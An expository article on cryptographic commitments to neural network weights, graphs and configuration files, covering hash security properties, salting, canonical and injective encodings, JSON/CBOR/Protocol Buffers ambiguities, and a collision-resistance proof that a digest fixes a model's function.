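# Cryptographic commitments to a neural network's weights and architecture

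## Hashes, commitments and the parts of a neural network

A cryptographic commitment to a neural network is a short published value that binds its publisher to one particular network. Anyone who later receives a network can check it against that value, and a substitute will fail the check. Publishers usually compute the value with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a string of fixed length called a digest. A digest from the widely used SHA-256 has 256 bits, so 64 hexadecimal characters can identify a file of many gigabytes.

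Such a value is needed because the model that customers use may not be the one that was tested. Suppose a developer gives a model to a laboratory, which tests it and publishes the results. Months later, a company sells access over the internet to what it says is the same model. Its customers have only the text they send and receive to tell whether the company runs the model that the laboratory tested.

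The company may have reasons to run a different model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the likely ones: a smaller model from the same family costs less, a quantized copy (which stores its weights at lower numerical precision) needs less memory, and under heavy load a provider may reroute requests to whichever variant is available. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) adds early exit, where the provider stops the computation before the last layers.

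Output alone is weak evidence of any of this. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to separate the text of four models from the text of their quantized copies, and accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, which is chance. The same kind of classifier separates unrelated models about 98 per cent of the time. Asking the models about their own size or precision succeeded in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. A provider can also recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the genuine model, or use the substitute for just a fraction of requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that no single response will reveal the second tactic. Statistical audits are improving, and *API-TAIL* evaluates one on 143,955 responses from real services. But an audit has to tolerate honest providers who choose a different temperature (the setting that governs randomness) or system prompt, because both shift the text.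 According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), auditors also typically see only a fixed user interface and control neither the sampling nor the logs.

A commitment fixes the model itself. Showing that this is the model that actually runs requires something more, such as a cryptographic proof or special hardware.

### What a model consists of

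Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, treats a network as a function from inputs to outputs that two things determine: its general set-up, meaning the type of network and its layers, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A network small enough for hand calculation has both. It computes

y = b·ReLU(a·x)

where x and y are pairs of numbers, a is the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), b is the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. For x = (1, 1), the product a·x is (1, 2). ReLU leaves it alone, since neither entry is negative. Multiplication by b gives 1 + 2 = 3 for the first entry and 2 for the second, so y = (3, 2). The file of this toy network also holds a third matrix, z, with rows (3, 0) and (0, 3), which no step uses. That can happen when a developer drops a layer and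 forgets its weights.

The matrices are tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks, keeps them in a dictionary that maps each layer to its parameter tensor. The dictionary also includes persistent buffers, which are numbers that a layer stores but doesn't learn as weights, such as running averages. Hugging Face's *safetensors* is a common format for storing tensors on disk. Each file starts with a header that lists every tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and the raw numbers follow. With 32-bit numbers, each toy matrix takes 16 bytes, so the header could place a at bytes 0 to 16, b at 16 to 32 and z at 32 to 48.

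The header has no field for the operations applied to the tensors. Deleting the ReLU from the toy network leaves the tensor file bit-for-bit identical. The output for (1, 1) also stays the same, so testing only that input would not reveal the change. For x = (1, −1), however, the original network outputs (1, 0) and the altered one outputs (−1, −2).

The tensor file lacks the computation graph, which describes the network as a set of operators and the data that flows between them. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), an open format for exchanging models, stores the graph as a sorted list of nodes without cycles, where each node specifies an operator, its inputs and its outputs. The toy network needs three nodes: a matrix multiplication of a and x, a ReLU, and a multiplication of b with the result. Nodes refer to stored tensors by name, and z would be a stored tensor that no node refers to.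 Each node also stores its operator's constant settings as attributes, such as the stride of a convolution, which is how far its window moves at each step, or the epsilon that keeps a normalisation layer from dividing by zero. Changing the stride changes the function even if every weight and connection stays the same.

A model comes with other files besides the graph. A language model works on numbers, so a tokenizer first cuts text into numbered pieces. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a configuration file, stored next to the weights, that lists the number of hidden layers, the number of attention heads and the vocabulary size. Hugging Face's small *custom_generate_example* repository also contains a chat template (the pattern that turns a conversation into one string of text), a list of extra tokens and a folder of custom code for generating text. Editing any of these can change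 the model's answer to a question even if the weights stay identical.

The model may also be represented differently in memory than in the file. ONNX expressly allows this, for instance while software optimises the graph. A file's digest therefore covers only the file, and someone still has to show that the server loaded it and ran it faithfully.

Published schemes differ in which of these parts they cover. Yao and colleagues commit to the weights and the graph separately. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to the weights and assumes that both sides already know the architecture. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses a digest meant to identify the model that ran. This digest covers the weights of a base model and of an adapter, a small set of added weights. The toy network would still pass a check of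 that digest if its ReLU were removed, unless something else fixed the graph.

### Three properties of hash functions

*Hash Functions*, a reference page from the US standards institute NIST, lists three properties that an approved hash function should have. Preimage resistance means that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given, randomly chosen digest. Second-preimage resistance means that nobody can feasibly find a different input with the same digest as a given one. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same digest.

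For a model, each property stops a different attacker. Preimage resistance stops an outsider who has only the digest from recovering the model. Second-preimage resistance stops a hosting company that has an honest developer's model from finding a cheaper one with the same digest. A dishonest developer has more freedom than either, because there is no existing digest to match. Only collision resistance stops the developer from preparing one model for the laboratory and another for the customers, and varying both until their digests agree, before publishing anything.

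A hash cut down to 16 bits, which has 65,536 possible digests, shows how much this freedom helps. Finding an input that produces one given digest takes tens of thousands of attempts, but finding any two inputs with the same digest takes only a few hundred, since each new digest can match any of the earlier ones. The developer would not run out of variants to try, because z in the toy network can take any value without changing any output.

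An n-bit digest generally offers about n/2 bits of protection against collisions, so NIST credits SHA-256 with 128 bits of collision resistance and 256 bits of preimage resistance. A machine that computed a billion billion hashes a second would need around ten trillion years to compute 2^128 of them. NIST puts second-preimage resistance at 256 bits minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of 512-bit blocks in the input. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights loses about 31 bits this way, which leaves 225, so its size is not a concern. The choice of hash function matters more, because the older SHA-1 offers fewer than 80 bits of collision resistance. NIST disallowed SHA-1 for digital signatures at the end of 2013, citing a published attack and the potential for brute force.

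Collisions exist even for SHA-256, because there are more possible files than digests. In *Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics*, Rogaway and Shrimpton point out that for any fixed function that compresses its input, there is an efficient program that prints a colliding pair, because the pair can be written into the program. Perhaps nobody can find that program, but they know of no way to express this in a formal definition. They therefore define collision resistance for a family of functions, from which a random key selects one before the attacker begins. SHA-256 is a single function without a key. The claim that it resists collisions is an unproven judgement about what people know how to compute, based on the failure of public attempts to break it.

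Rogaway and Shrimpton also work out which properties imply which. Under the standard definitions, collision resistance implies second-preimage resistance, because a second preimage and the original input form a collision. Collision resistance implies preimage resistance only to the extent that the function compresses its input. For example, a hash function that returned its input unchanged would have no collisions, but anyone could read the input from the output.

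### Commitment, opening, binding and hiding

A commitment is a short value that someone publishes to fix an object they can later reveal or prove things about. The opening is the data that shows which object they committed to. In the simplest scheme, the developer publishes C = H(m), where H is the hash function and m is the model written out as bytes. The opening is m itself, which a verifier hashes and compares with C. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking training runs, uses the terms in much the same way. The model owner puts commitments to the initial model and the training data on a blockchain while the files stay elsewhere, and an opening later proves that a particular chunk belongs to the committed object.

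A commitment is binding if nobody can feasibly open it to two different objects. For C = H(m), two different openings would be two byte strings with the same digest, which is a collision. This argument extends from byte strings to models only if the encoding is injective, meaning that it never gives two different models the same bytes.

A commitment is hiding if it reveals nothing about the object before the opening. A plain hash is not hiding whenever outsiders can guess the object. Every entry of the toy network's three matrices is 0, 1, 2 or 3, so someone who knows this and the file format has 4^12 = 16,777,216 candidates to try. A laptop can hash them all in well under a minute, and the candidate whose digest equals C is the model. Preimage resistance doesn't prevent this attack, because its standard definition, as Rogaway and Shrimpton give it, assumes that the input is a random string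 of some length, while the toy network is one of a small set of candidates.

Nobody can enumerate all possible weights of a large private model, but often the secret is only which of ten public models a service uses, whether the copy that leaked last week is the one in production, or which of a few likely system prompts the company chose. An outsider can find the answer by hashing each candidate and comparing the result with the published hash. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* states that hashes of private values reveal nothing about them, and Berghoff makes a similar claim for the intermediate digests of a tree built over training data. Both claims hold only for values that outsiders cannot guess.

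The usual remedy is a salt, a fresh random string r that is, say, 256 bits long. The developer publishes C = H(r‖m), the digest of r followed by m, keeps r secret, and later opens the commitment by revealing r and m. An outsider who guesses the right model can no longer confirm the guess without also finding r. The commitment is still binding because r has a fixed length and the verifier knows where it ends, so opening it to a different model would require a collision. Salting also keeps observers from learning that two companies share a model, since plain commitments to the same model are identical, while salted ones look unrelated.

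Hiding requires a stronger assumption than binding. If a hash function were changed to append the last bit of its input to every digest, it would remain just as collision resistant but would leak one bit of the model, even with a salt. Users of the salted scheme assume that SHA-256 has no such leak and that its output looks random to anyone who lacks r. If the model is public from the start, the plain hash is enough. It also avoids the risk that the developer loses r, without which nobody can open the commitment.

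### Signatures, checksums and watermarks

A digest does not show who published it. An attacker who breaks into a developer's website can replace both the model and the digest beside it, and the two will match. Berghoff therefore insists on a digital signature over the top digest, and on authentication of that signature, for example through certificates that tie keys to names. A signed commitment shows that the holder of a key vouches for a particular model, but the same developer can sign a different model on the same day, and both signatures will be valid.

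A checksum looks like a digest but protects only against accidental changes. The simplest kind adds up all the numbers in the file. Swapping a and b in the toy network leaves this sum at 12 but changes the output for (1, 1) from (3, 2) to (2, 2). Better checksums such as CRC-32 catch such errors and nearly all transmission faults. They don't protect against deliberate changes, because anyone can calculate the four bytes that give an altered file the original checksum.

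A watermark is a mark placed in a model, or in the text it produces, to make it recognisable later. Unlike computing a commitment, placing a watermark in the weights changes the model. A watermark also does not identify one specific model. Cai and colleagues note that several models behind one service may share the same text watermark, so a provider can replace the model and keep the watermark. Designers usually want a watermark to survive small edits to the model, much as a perceptual hash is meant to give similar images similar values. By contrast, changing a single bit of a single weight changes about half the bits of a cryptographic digest.

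## When bytes stand for exactly one model

A hash function takes bytes, so a developer who commits to a model must first write the model out as bytes. A program called an encoder does this. Another program, the decoder, turns the bytes back into a model, or may reject them, for example if the file is damaged. If an encoder writes two different models as the same bytes, the developer can open one commitment to either of them, however good the hash function is.

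### Four properties of an encoding

Descriptions of file formats often use "deterministic" and "canonical" as if they meant the same thing. A commitment depends on four separate properties:

- An encoding is deterministic if the same program always writes the same model as the same bytes.
- It is injective if two different models never get the same bytes.
- It is unique, or non-malleable, if the decoder accepts only one byte string for each model.
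- It is unambiguous if every decoder in use reads the same model from the same bytes.

An encoding can have one of these properties without another. An encoder that rounds every weight to a whole number is deterministic but not injective, because 0.9 and 1.1 both become 1. An encoder that stores the save time in the file can be injective but is not deterministic. *Canonicalization Failures as a Recurring Vulnerability Class* (Brömme, 2026, working draft) gives the example of an encoder that always writes one half as "1/2", while its decoder also reads "2/4" as one half. This encoder is deterministic, but the encoding is not unique.

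The fourth property can fail even if the other three hold. Suppose two companies write decoders for a format that stores each 2×2 matrix as a bare list of four numbers. One decoder fills the matrix row by row, and the other fills it column by column. Each decoder accepts exactly one list per matrix, so neither company notices a problem. But the first decoder reads the list 1, 1, 0, 1 as matrix b of the toy network, while the second reads it as a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Both decoders read matrices a and z the same way. For x = (1, 1), the first company's network outputs (3, 2) and the second company's network outputs (1, 3).

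A canonical encoding is injective and unique. Two round trips are enough to establish both properties. Here enc(m) is the bytes of model m, and dec(b) is the model that the decoder reads from bytes b.

If dec(enc(m)) = m for every model m, the encoding is injective. If two models m and m′ have the same bytes, decoding those bytes gives both m and m′, so m = m′.

If enc(dec(b)) = b for every byte string b that the decoder accepts, then each model has at most one accepted encoding. If b and b′ decode to the same model, encoding that model gives both b and b′, so b = b′.

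Wallez, Protzenko and Bhargavan, in *Comparse*, base their framework for secure data formats on these two conditions, which they call non-ambiguity and representation unicity. Their software requires a proof of both before it accepts a format. Programmers can also enforce the second condition in a permissive decoder by encoding the result again and rejecting the input unless the two match byte for byte.

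### Joining parts without marking where they end

Most hashing libraries accept data in pieces and treat the pieces as one long string. Feeding in "ab" and then "c" therefore gives the same digest as feeding in "a" and then "bc".

The same thing can happen with weights. Suppose a script hashes the numbers in a, b and z one after another, without their shapes. For the toy network it hashes the sequence

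1, 0, 0, 2, 1, 1, 0, 1, 3, 0, 0, 3.

A second network uses the same formula, y = b·ReLU(a·x), but has three rows in a and no unused matrix. Its a has the rows (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and its b has the rows (0, 1, 3) and (0, 0, 3). Written out, these are the same twelve numbers in the same order as the original's. For x = (1, 1), this network outputs (8, 6) and the original outputs (3, 2). A developer could have a laboratory test one network and then sell the other under the same digest.

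Wallez and colleagues explain why programmers overlook such mistakes. When software sends a message over a network, other software has to decode it, so somebody usually notices when the bytes have two readings. But the input of a hash or signature function is often never decoded. One published attack on TLS 1.2, a protocol that secures web traffic, reused a server's signature from one kind of connection set-up to impersonate the server in another kind, because the signed bytes had a valid meaning in both.

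The usual repair is to write the length of each part in front of it. Let L(s) be the number of bytes in s, written as an integer that always takes eight bytes. The encoder writes the pair (s, t) as

L(s) ‖ s ‖ L(t) ‖ t

where ‖ means joining. This is injective. Suppose that (s, t) and (s′, t′) give the same bytes. The first eight bytes agree, so s and s′ have the same length. The bytes after that agree too, and s and s′ fill the same number of them, so s = s′. Removing this part from both strings leaves L(t) ‖ t and L(t′) ‖ t′, and the same argument gives t = t′.

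The proof extends to lists with any number of items by removing one item at a time. Neither list can run out before the other, because every item takes up at least the eight bytes that encode its length.

The length field must have a fixed size. If the encoder wrote lengths as ordinary decimal digits, the single string "9xxxxxxxxx", which has ten characters, would become "109xxxxxxxxx". The list of "0" and "xxxxxxxxx" would also become "109xxxxxxxxx", so a decoder could not tell whether the first length was 1 or 10. Separating the parts with commas also fails if a part may contain a comma.

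Wallez and colleagues prove a more general theorem. They call a format non-extensible if no valid encoding is the beginning of a longer valid encoding, so a decoder can always tell where an encoding ends. Joining two parts is safe if both formats are non-ambiguous and the first is also non-extensible. The last part needs no length, because it ends where the input ends. In a list, every item must also take at least one byte. Otherwise a list of three empty items and a list of five empty items would both encode to zero bytes.

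An encoder has to write each tensor's shape and number type as well as its length, because sixteen bytes could be a 2×2 matrix of 32-bit numbers, a row of four such numbers or a row of eight 16-bit ones. If it leaves out the shape or type, the format is what Wallez and colleagues call data-dependent, meaning that nobody can interpret the bytes without information from elsewhere. They recommend a single self-contained format for everything a protocol hashes, but accept that a data-dependent one can be secure if something else authenticates the missing information. A scheme that hashes only the weights and assumes that both sides know the architecture uses a data-dependent format, and the architecture is the missing information.

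### Several byte strings for one model

CBOR (Concise Binary Object Representation), a binary format similar to the text format JSON, deliberately lets encoders write the same value in more than one way. The shape of matrix a is the list [2, 2]. In hexadecimal, a CBOR encoder may write it as 82 02 02, where 82 marks the start of a list of two items. It may also write 9f 02 02 ff, where 9f opens a list of unstated length and ff closes it. Lundblade (2026) explains in *CBOR Serialization and Determinism* that the second form suits small devices that must start sending a list before they know how long it will be. An encoder can also write the number 0 as 00, 18 00 or 19 00 00.

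Nobody can use this freedom to open a commitment to two different models, because all of these byte strings stand for the same model. But an honest verifier who re-encodes the model may choose a different byte string from the developer's, get a different digest, and reject a genuine model.

A digest also stops working as a name for the model. Suppose a cloud company keeps a list of digests of models that it refuses to host. Someone whose model is on the list can save it with the tensors in a different order and upload it under a new digest. A canonical encoding would prevent this, but they could still get a new digest by changing one number in the unused matrix z.

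Brömme describes a similar problem with ECDSA, a common signature scheme. An ECDSA signature is a pair of numbers (r, s). If it is valid, then so is (r, n − s), where n is a constant of the scheme, and anyone who sees the first can calculate the second without the secret key. Software that identifies a transaction by a hash over its signature can therefore give the same transaction two identifiers. The fix is to accept only the version where s is at most n/2. The blockchain Ethereum enforces this rule for transactions, but its built-in function for recovering a signer from a signature still accepts both versions, so programmers who call it in their own contracts must enforce the rule themselves.

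In a draft, Brömme argues that every failure of this kind involves either several codes for one object or one code for several objects. This is true when the accepted codes and their meanings are fixed, so it doesn't cover disagreement between decoders. Brömme does not claim to have discovered the problem. Since most real incidents have several causes, Brömme claims only that canonical encodings would have made such failures harder to exploit.

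To make an encoding unique, its designer has to remove every choice. The encoder sorts named fields by a fixed rule and writes each integer in its shortest form. For each field, it either always writes the field or omits it exactly when it has its default value. The decoder has to reject any file that breaks these rules, because otherwise anyone could still produce an unsorted file that it would accept.

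Optional fields need care, because carelessly removing the choice to omit them can make the encoding non-injective. Suppose a file gives no epsilon for a normalisation layer, and the software defaults to 0.00001. An encoder that writes 0 for every missing number would give this layer the same bytes as an otherwise identical layer whose epsilon is zero.

### Hashing the file or hashing the structure

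A verifier can compute a model's digest in two ways. It can hash the file's bytes exactly as received, or it can decode the file, re-encode the result under fixed rules, and hash that.

Hashing the file needs no canonical encoding, because the developer and the verifier have the same bytes. Other byte strings may stand for the same model, as long as everyone who decodes this file gets the same model from it. Lundblade points out that most applications that hash or sign CBOR data are in this situation, because the recipient gets the exact bytes that the sender signed. Deterministic encoding is necessary only when each side has to build the bytes itself.

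A developer and a verifier can have the same model but no common file to hash. The developer may have published one file format while the verifier has another, or the verifier may have only the tensors in a computer's memory. One side may also split a large model over thirty files while the other keeps it in one. In these cases, both sides have to encode the same structure with the same canonical encoder.

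A file digest tends to produce false alarms, because it changes when somebody saves the same model again with a newer version of the software. A structural digest can miss a real change if the encoder drops or merges something that affects the output. Missing a change is worse than spending time on a false alarm, because it defeats the purpose of the commitment. The file digest is therefore the better default whenever the file itself can accompany the model. A developer who expects conversions can publish a structural digest alongside it.

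With structural hashing, the server should load the bytes that the canonical encoder produced rather than the original file, because the digest covers those bytes. The verifier's decoder may have ignored part of the original file, such as a field it didn't recognise, and that part may take effect if the server loads the file with a different decoder.

### Two decoders and one file

JSON is the usual format for a model's configuration file. It stores named values, and its standard, RFC 8259, recommends that the names within an object be unique but doesn't insist on it. Suppose that the configuration file of the toy network contains

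{"activation": "relu", "activation": "none"}

*An Exploration of JSON Interoperability Vulnerabilities*, a survey of 49 JSON decoders by the security firm Bishop Fox, found that Python's standard decoder keeps the last of two values with the same name. A fast decoder for the Go language keeps the first. A laboratory that used the Go decoder would test the network with its ReLU, and a company that used Python would run it without the ReLU. The two would get different outputs for an input such as (1, −1), even though the file and its digest are identical in both places.

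Bishop Fox demonstrated this on a small online shop built for the purpose. An order listed the quantity of one product twice, first as −1 and then as 1. The order-checking program, written in Python, read the quantity as 1 and accepted it. The payment program, written in Go, read it as −1. The shop would have shipped goods worth $700 for $300.

Decoders disagree about more than duplicate names. Different decoders in the survey read the same 96-digit number exactly, as a rounded value, as zero or as the largest 64-bit integer. One decoder removed invalid characters from names, which made two different names identical. Some decoders accept comments, while others reject them or read them as data.

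Decoding the file and encoding it again doesn't always resolve duplicate names. One C++ library writes the duplicates back out. One Java library returned the first value when a program read the name but wrote the second value when it saved the object.

Every programming language in the survey had at least one decoder with potentially risky behaviour, according to lead researcher Jake Miller's technical write-up, quoted by the web-security company PortSwigger. He added that most of these behaviours are harmless when only one decoder is involved, so nobody classes them as vulnerabilities of that decoder. A model commitment has to work with several decoders from the start, because the developer, the laboratory and the hosting company may all use different software.

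Binary formats with detailed standards have the same problem. In *VUPER*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) wrote a decoder for a format used in mobile networks and proved it correct. They compared it with eleven existing decoders, four of them commercial, on 5G and vehicle-to-vehicle messages. They found 20 types of inconsistency, including corrupted values and checks that were too lenient, and used some of them to build four working attacks on open-source network software.

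A developer can limit the risk by naming the exact format and version alongside the digest, and by requiring decoders to reject duplicate names and any data left over at the end. These rules make the file unambiguous, but the same model can still be encoded in more than one way.

### Protocol Buffers, CBOR and JSON

Protocol Buffers is a binary format from Google that identifies fields by number. ONNX, an exchange format for computation graphs, uses it to store files. Protobuf's official documentation page *Proto Serialization Is Not Canonical* warns against treating a saved message as a fingerprint of its contents.

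Unknown fields are part of the difficulty. When a program reads a field that its version of the message definition lacks, it keeps the bytes and writes them back later, so that old and new software can work together. Those bytes may be raw data or a nested message with fields of its own. The program would have to sort the fields of a nested message but leave raw data unchanged, and it can't distinguish the two because both have the same type marker.

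The designers of Protocol Buffers deliberately leave the order of fields undefined so that they can optimise the software, and in some configurations they scramble it to stop programmers from relying on it. Protocol Buffers also has a deterministic mode, but its output can change when somebody updates the library, alters the message definition or compiles the program with different settings. The documentation recommends that anyone who needs a fingerprint write a function for it by hand and name every field in it. ONNX models are stored in this format, so a hash should be taken from the file as it arrived, because loading and saving the model can change its bytes.

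Canonical forms nevertheless exist for all three formats. Cosmos' *ADR 027* (2020), a design document for a blockchain toolkit, defines one for a subset of Protocol Buffers, but it is still marked "proposed". *RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines one for JSON, but it is an informational document, not an internet standard. CBOR's own standard includes rules for deterministic encoding, and Bormann's draft *CBOR Common Deterministic Encoding (CDE)* (2025) clarifies them.

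| Choice to remove | Canonical JSON | Deterministic CBOR | Protocol Buffers subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of fields | By name, as UTF-16 text | By the encoded bytes of the name | By field number |
| Duplicate fields | Forbidden | Invalid | Forbidden |
| Numbers | One decimal form per 64-bit value | Shortest form that keeps the value | Shortest form for integers |
| Layout | No spaces or line breaks | Length always stated first | Lists of numbers packed together |
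| Default values | No special rule | No special rule | Left out |
| Excluded | NaN and infinity | Nothing relevant here | Maps and unknown fields |

These rules remove a lot of variation. According to Cosmos, a Protocol Buffers decoder that expects a 32-bit number can ignore up to 38 bits of what it reads, so one number could have about 275 billion different encodings.

The orders in the first row of the table differ. Canonical JSON puts the name "aa" before "b", as a dictionary would. Deterministic CBOR puts "b" first because each encoded name starts with its length. Even programs that sort names as text can produce different orders, since UTF-16 and the more common UTF-8 order some emoji and rare characters differently. A developer who publishes a digest "of the sorted fields" therefore also has to state the sorting rule.

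A canonical encoding is injective only over values that its format can distinguish. Canonical JSON treats every number as a 64-bit floating-point value. In one example from Rundgren and colleagues, 333333333.33333329 becomes 333333333.3333333. Integers above about nine quadrillion can also lose precision. For example, 9007199254740993 becomes 9007199254740992, so two models that differ only in having these two numbers as random seeds would share a digest. Rundgren and colleagues recommend storing such numbers as text.

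Canonical JSON also writes both 0 and −0 as "0", but in floating-point arithmetic 1/0 is plus infinity and 1/−0 is minus infinity. If a network divides by a stored number, changing that number from 0 to −0 could therefore change the network's output without changing its digest.

CBOR distinguishes −0 from 0 and the integer 1 from the floating-point 1.0, but its rules shorten every floating-point number as far as the value allows, so 1.0 always takes 16 bits, as Bormann points out. The toy network's weights are all small whole numbers, so if an encoder writes them as separate CBOR numbers, a 32-bit copy and a 16-bit copy of the network get the same bytes, even though the two can round their intermediate results differently. The encoder therefore has to record the number type in a separate field.

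Deterministic CBOR also has two current drafts, which treat NaN ("not a number") differently. NaN is the result of an invalid operation such as dividing zero by zero, and floating-point formats have many bit patterns for it. Bormann's draft keeps these patterns distinct, while Lundblade's allows only one. Bormann's also notes that most uses of deterministic encoding need a decoder that checks the rules, whereas Lundblade's adds no requirements for decoders. An ordinary decoder that follows Lundblade's draft may therefore accept unsorted fields, so a verifier who wants uniqueness has to add the check.

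### Formats with machine-checked proofs

Rules like these are easy to get slightly wrong, so researchers have started to prove them correct by computer. Wallez and colleagues did this for the formats of TLS 1.3 and of MLS, a standard for encrypted group messaging. They build complex formats from a few simple operations, such as joining two parts or repeating one, and prove once for each operation when it preserves the two round trips.

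Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic*, gave the first proof that deterministic CBOR is non-malleable. They define this to mean that if a decoder reads the same value from two inputs, the bytes it used from each must be identical. Their library, EverCBOR, is part of EverParse, an older collection of verified decoders. They proved that EverCBOR's C and Rust code follows the CBOR rules and has no memory errors, and they found its speed and memory use competitive with ordinary CBOR libraries.

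A second tool, EverCDDL, checks descriptions written in CDDL, a language for specifying which fields a CBOR message contains. A careless description can be ambiguous even if every number and string in the message is canonical. EverCDDL produces an encoder and a decoder only if it can prove that the described format is unambiguous and non-malleable. Ramananandro and colleagues had to adapt two published descriptions, one for signed messages and one for secure start-up of devices, before they could prove this for them.

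These proofs concern CBOR values, so someone still has to decide how to represent a model as one. If the toy network's tensors go into a list, [a, b, z] and [b, a, z] are different values with different bytes, and both are canonical CBOR. If the tensors go into a map keyed by name, the sorting rule allows only one order. Bormann calls the choice of representation the application's responsibility and keeps it out of the encoding rules.

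The last difficulty, which Zhou and colleagues had to solve for mobile networks, is that formats grow over time. An older phone must accept a message with fields that a later standard added, but it skips those fields and loses them if it encodes the message again. Strict uniqueness then fails, so Zhou and colleagues prove it only for messages without unknown fields. For other messages, they prove only that the decoded message can be encoded again.

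That compromise suits a phone network, where refusing a message means a dropped connection. It is dangerous for structural hashing of models, because if an old encoder drops a new field, two models that differ only in that field get the same digest. A verifier's software should therefore refuse any model with a field it doesn't support, even though verifiers must then update their software before they can check newer models.

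## Why a collision-resistant hash of the encoding fixes the model's function

A published digest can fix what a network computes, and the proof is short. Let M be a model, enc an injective encoding, H a hash function and C = H(enc(M)) the published commitment. To open C, the developer hands over a model. The verifier encodes it, hashes the bytes and compares the result with C.

Suppose that someone manages to open C to two different models, M and M′.

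1. Both models pass the check, so H(enc(M)) = C and H(enc(M′)) = C.
2. M and M′ are different, and enc never gives two different models the same bytes, so enc(M) and enc(M′) are different byte strings.
3. Two different byte strings with the same digest are a collision for H.

Cryptographers call this kind of argument a reduction, because it turns one attack into another. Here the conversion is easy to write as a program. The program runs the attack on the commitment, encodes the two models that come out, and prints both byte strings. It succeeds whenever the attack does, so

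Pr[the program prints a collision] ≥ Pr[the attack opens C to two models].

The program takes only as long as the attack plus two encodings, so if finding a collision is infeasible, so is opening C to two different models.

An execution specification E states everything besides the weights and graph that affects the output, such as the arithmetic, the tokenizer and the rule for sampling the next word. M and E therefore determine F(M, E), the function that M computes under E. If the function changes while E stays the same, the model must have changed. For example, the toy network gives different outputs for (1, −1) with and without its ReLU, so a developer would need a collision to open one commitment to both versions.

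The proof holds only if E stays the same. If C covers only M, a hosting company can load the committed file, round its weights to 8 bits in memory, and truthfully report that the file matches C. A developer can rule this out by encoding E together with M, so that C = H(enc(M, E)), or by publishing E in the same signed statement as C.

Yao and colleagues include part of E in the commitment that a provider posts with each result. The provider joins the digests of the weights, graph, input and output with a description of the run, and hashes the resulting string with SHA-256. The description lists the type of device, the versions of its kernels (the low-level programs that carry out each operator) and the number types. The four digests come first and have fixed lengths, so the string can be divided into its parts in only one way. To claim a different kernel version later under the same commitment,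 a provider would need to find a SHA-256 collision. Even with all this fixed, rounding can differ slightly from run to run, so Yao and colleagues accept outputs within a tolerance.

The proof changes slightly if the verifier hashes the file as it arrived. Two openings are then two files with the same hash. If the files are identical, the same decoder reads the same model from both, and if they differ, they are a collision. This version doesn't use enc, but it relies on everyone's decoder reading the file in the same way.

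### Collisions exist, but nobody can find one

Nobody can feasibly find two different models with the same commitment, although such pairs exist. The toy network stores twelve 32-bit numbers, which gives 2^384 possible settings, but SHA-256 has only 2^256 digests. On average, 2^128 settings share each digest.

The general way to look for a collision is to hash many inputs and check whether any two digests match. Among q inputs there are about q²/2 pairs. If digests behave like random 256-bit numbers, each pair matches with probability 2^−256, so the chance of at least one collision is about q²/2^257 when this value is small. A more exact formula gives 39 per cent at q = 2^128, which is why cryptographers say the attack takes about 2^128 hashes.

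The same formula gives the chance of an accidental collision. If developers published 2^60 different models, which is more than a billion billion, the chance that any two shared a SHA-256 digest would be about 2^120/2^257 = 2^−137. That is less likely than winning a lottery with odds of one in 14 million five times in a row, so only deliberate attacks matter in practice.

A large model doesn't make such an attack slower. SHA-256 reads its input in 64-byte blocks and updates a 256-bit internal state after each one. An attacker can put the part that varies at the end of the file, compute the state for everything before it once, and then hash only the last few blocks for each attempt. In the toy network's file, the last 16 bytes hold the unused matrix z, which alone has 2^128 possible values.

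A long file doesn't make collisions easier to find either. Rogaway (2007), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, proves this for the Merkle–Damgård construction, the block-by-block design that SHA-256 uses. At each step, a small function takes the next block and the current state, 96 bytes in all for SHA-256, and returns a new state of 32 bytes. Suppose that two files have the same digest:

- If their lengths differ, so do their last blocks, because the hash function writes the length of the file there. The small function then returned the same state for two different inputs.
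- If their lengths are equal, one can go back from the end to the last step at which the inputs differed. Everything after that step is identical, so the small function must have returned the same state there too.

Any collision between two files of 100 gigabytes therefore contains a collision between two inputs of 96 bytes.

### What collision resistance means for one fixed function

A program that prints a SHA-256 collision must exist, even though nobody knows how to write it. Rogaway notes that such a program can be tiny, because two of the strings with at most n bits must share an n-bit digest. For SHA-256, the program would need to store at most 64 bytes of data.

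Rogaway objects that the usual remedy, drawing the function at random from a family, doesn't describe real hash functions. NIST never claimed to have chosen SHA-1 this way, and it isn't clear what the other members of the family would be.

Rogaway keeps the same hash function and changes the theorem. Security theorems usually have the form "if an effective attack on the protocol exists, then an effective way to find collisions exists". For SHA-256 this is trivially true, because an effective way to find collisions exists whether or not anyone knows it. Rogaway asks for an explicit procedure that turns any attack on the protocol into a collision. The theorem then becomes "if you know how to attack the protocol, you know how to find a collision".

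The program described above is such a recipe. It uses only the two models that the attack produces, so it works regardless of how the attack finds them. Anyone who could open a SHA-256 commitment to two different models could therefore quickly produce a SHA-256 collision, and nobody has ever published one.

Rogaway applies the same method to signatures, and the argument covers a developer who signs the digest of each model. Suppose an attacker presents a valid signature on a model that the developer never signed. If the model's digest equals that of a signed model, the attacker has found a collision. Otherwise, the attacker has forged a signature on a new digest. A signed commitment is therefore safe only while both the hash function and the signature scheme remain secure.

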